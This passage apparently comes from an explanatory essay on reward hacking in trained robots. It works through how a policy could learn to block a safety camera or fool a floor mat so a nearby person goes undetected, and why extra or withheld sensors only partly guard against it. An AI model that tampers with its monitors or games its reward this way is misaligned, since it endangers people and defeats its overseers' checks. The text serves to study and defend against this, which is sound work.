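| State of the view | d as reported | q | Robustness |
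|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.3 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Blocked, and the software detects it | 5 | 0.4 | −0.35 |
| Blocked, but the software takes it for a clear view | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |

The rule detects a fogged lens, a dark image or a box that fills half the picture. It also lowers the reward for hiding someone from 4.5 to 0.1, below the 0.25 for stopping.

The last row remains because the software computes q from the same images as d, so the equal-readings argument applies to both. If the policy trains on the new rule, training can also favor movements that hide a person while q stays high.

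### Sensors that the robot cannot reach

A pressure-sensitive floor mat around the robot works on a different physical principle from a camera. The rule can use the smaller of the two distances. When the camera reports 5 m and the mat detects a person at 0.3 m, the robustness is correctly −0.2. This causes more false alarms. If each sensor wrongly detects someone nearby 1% of the time, the robot slows down unnecessarily almost 2% of the time.

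Using two sensors gives less protection against failures that training rewards than against failures that happen by chance. Suppose the original policy hides a person from the camera once in 100 encounters and independently keeps them off the mat's readings once in 100, so that both happen together once in 10,000. With β = 1 and the 4.5 reward from before, the best policy would do both in about 1% of encounters. With β = 0.5, which penalises changes from the original policy less, it would do both in about 48%.

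The policy can learn this only if it encounters the combination. The drawer training ran for 5,040 episodes. With one chance per episode, an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 60% chance of never occurring, while one with a probability of 1 in 100 would occur about 50 times. An independent second sensor can therefore protect a short training run, but it protects a long one less. It helps least when one action disturbs both sensors, much as a bad batch can affect all the glucose sensors in a box.

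Putting a sensor where the robot cannot affect it is a better defence, because it removes the path from action to s. A mat under a fixed floor plate or a camera behind a window beyond the arm's reach comes close. A mobile robot that carries all its sensors has no such place for them, and a robot may still block a distant camera's view by moving a tall object.

Another option is to leave one sensor out of training and use it only to check the result. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes the hope that further sensors or experiments would reveal tampering with the original ones, and presents cases where ARC expects such proposals to fail. *Some hacky ELK ideas* suggests that a withheld sensor works best if it provides a kind of data that training did not use at all, and if fooling it takes different work from fooling the others.

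A camera on the other side of the table would have exposed the robot hand's fake grasp. But if engineers reject every policy that fails this check and keep training new ones until one passes, they are also selecting for policies that look right from the second camera.
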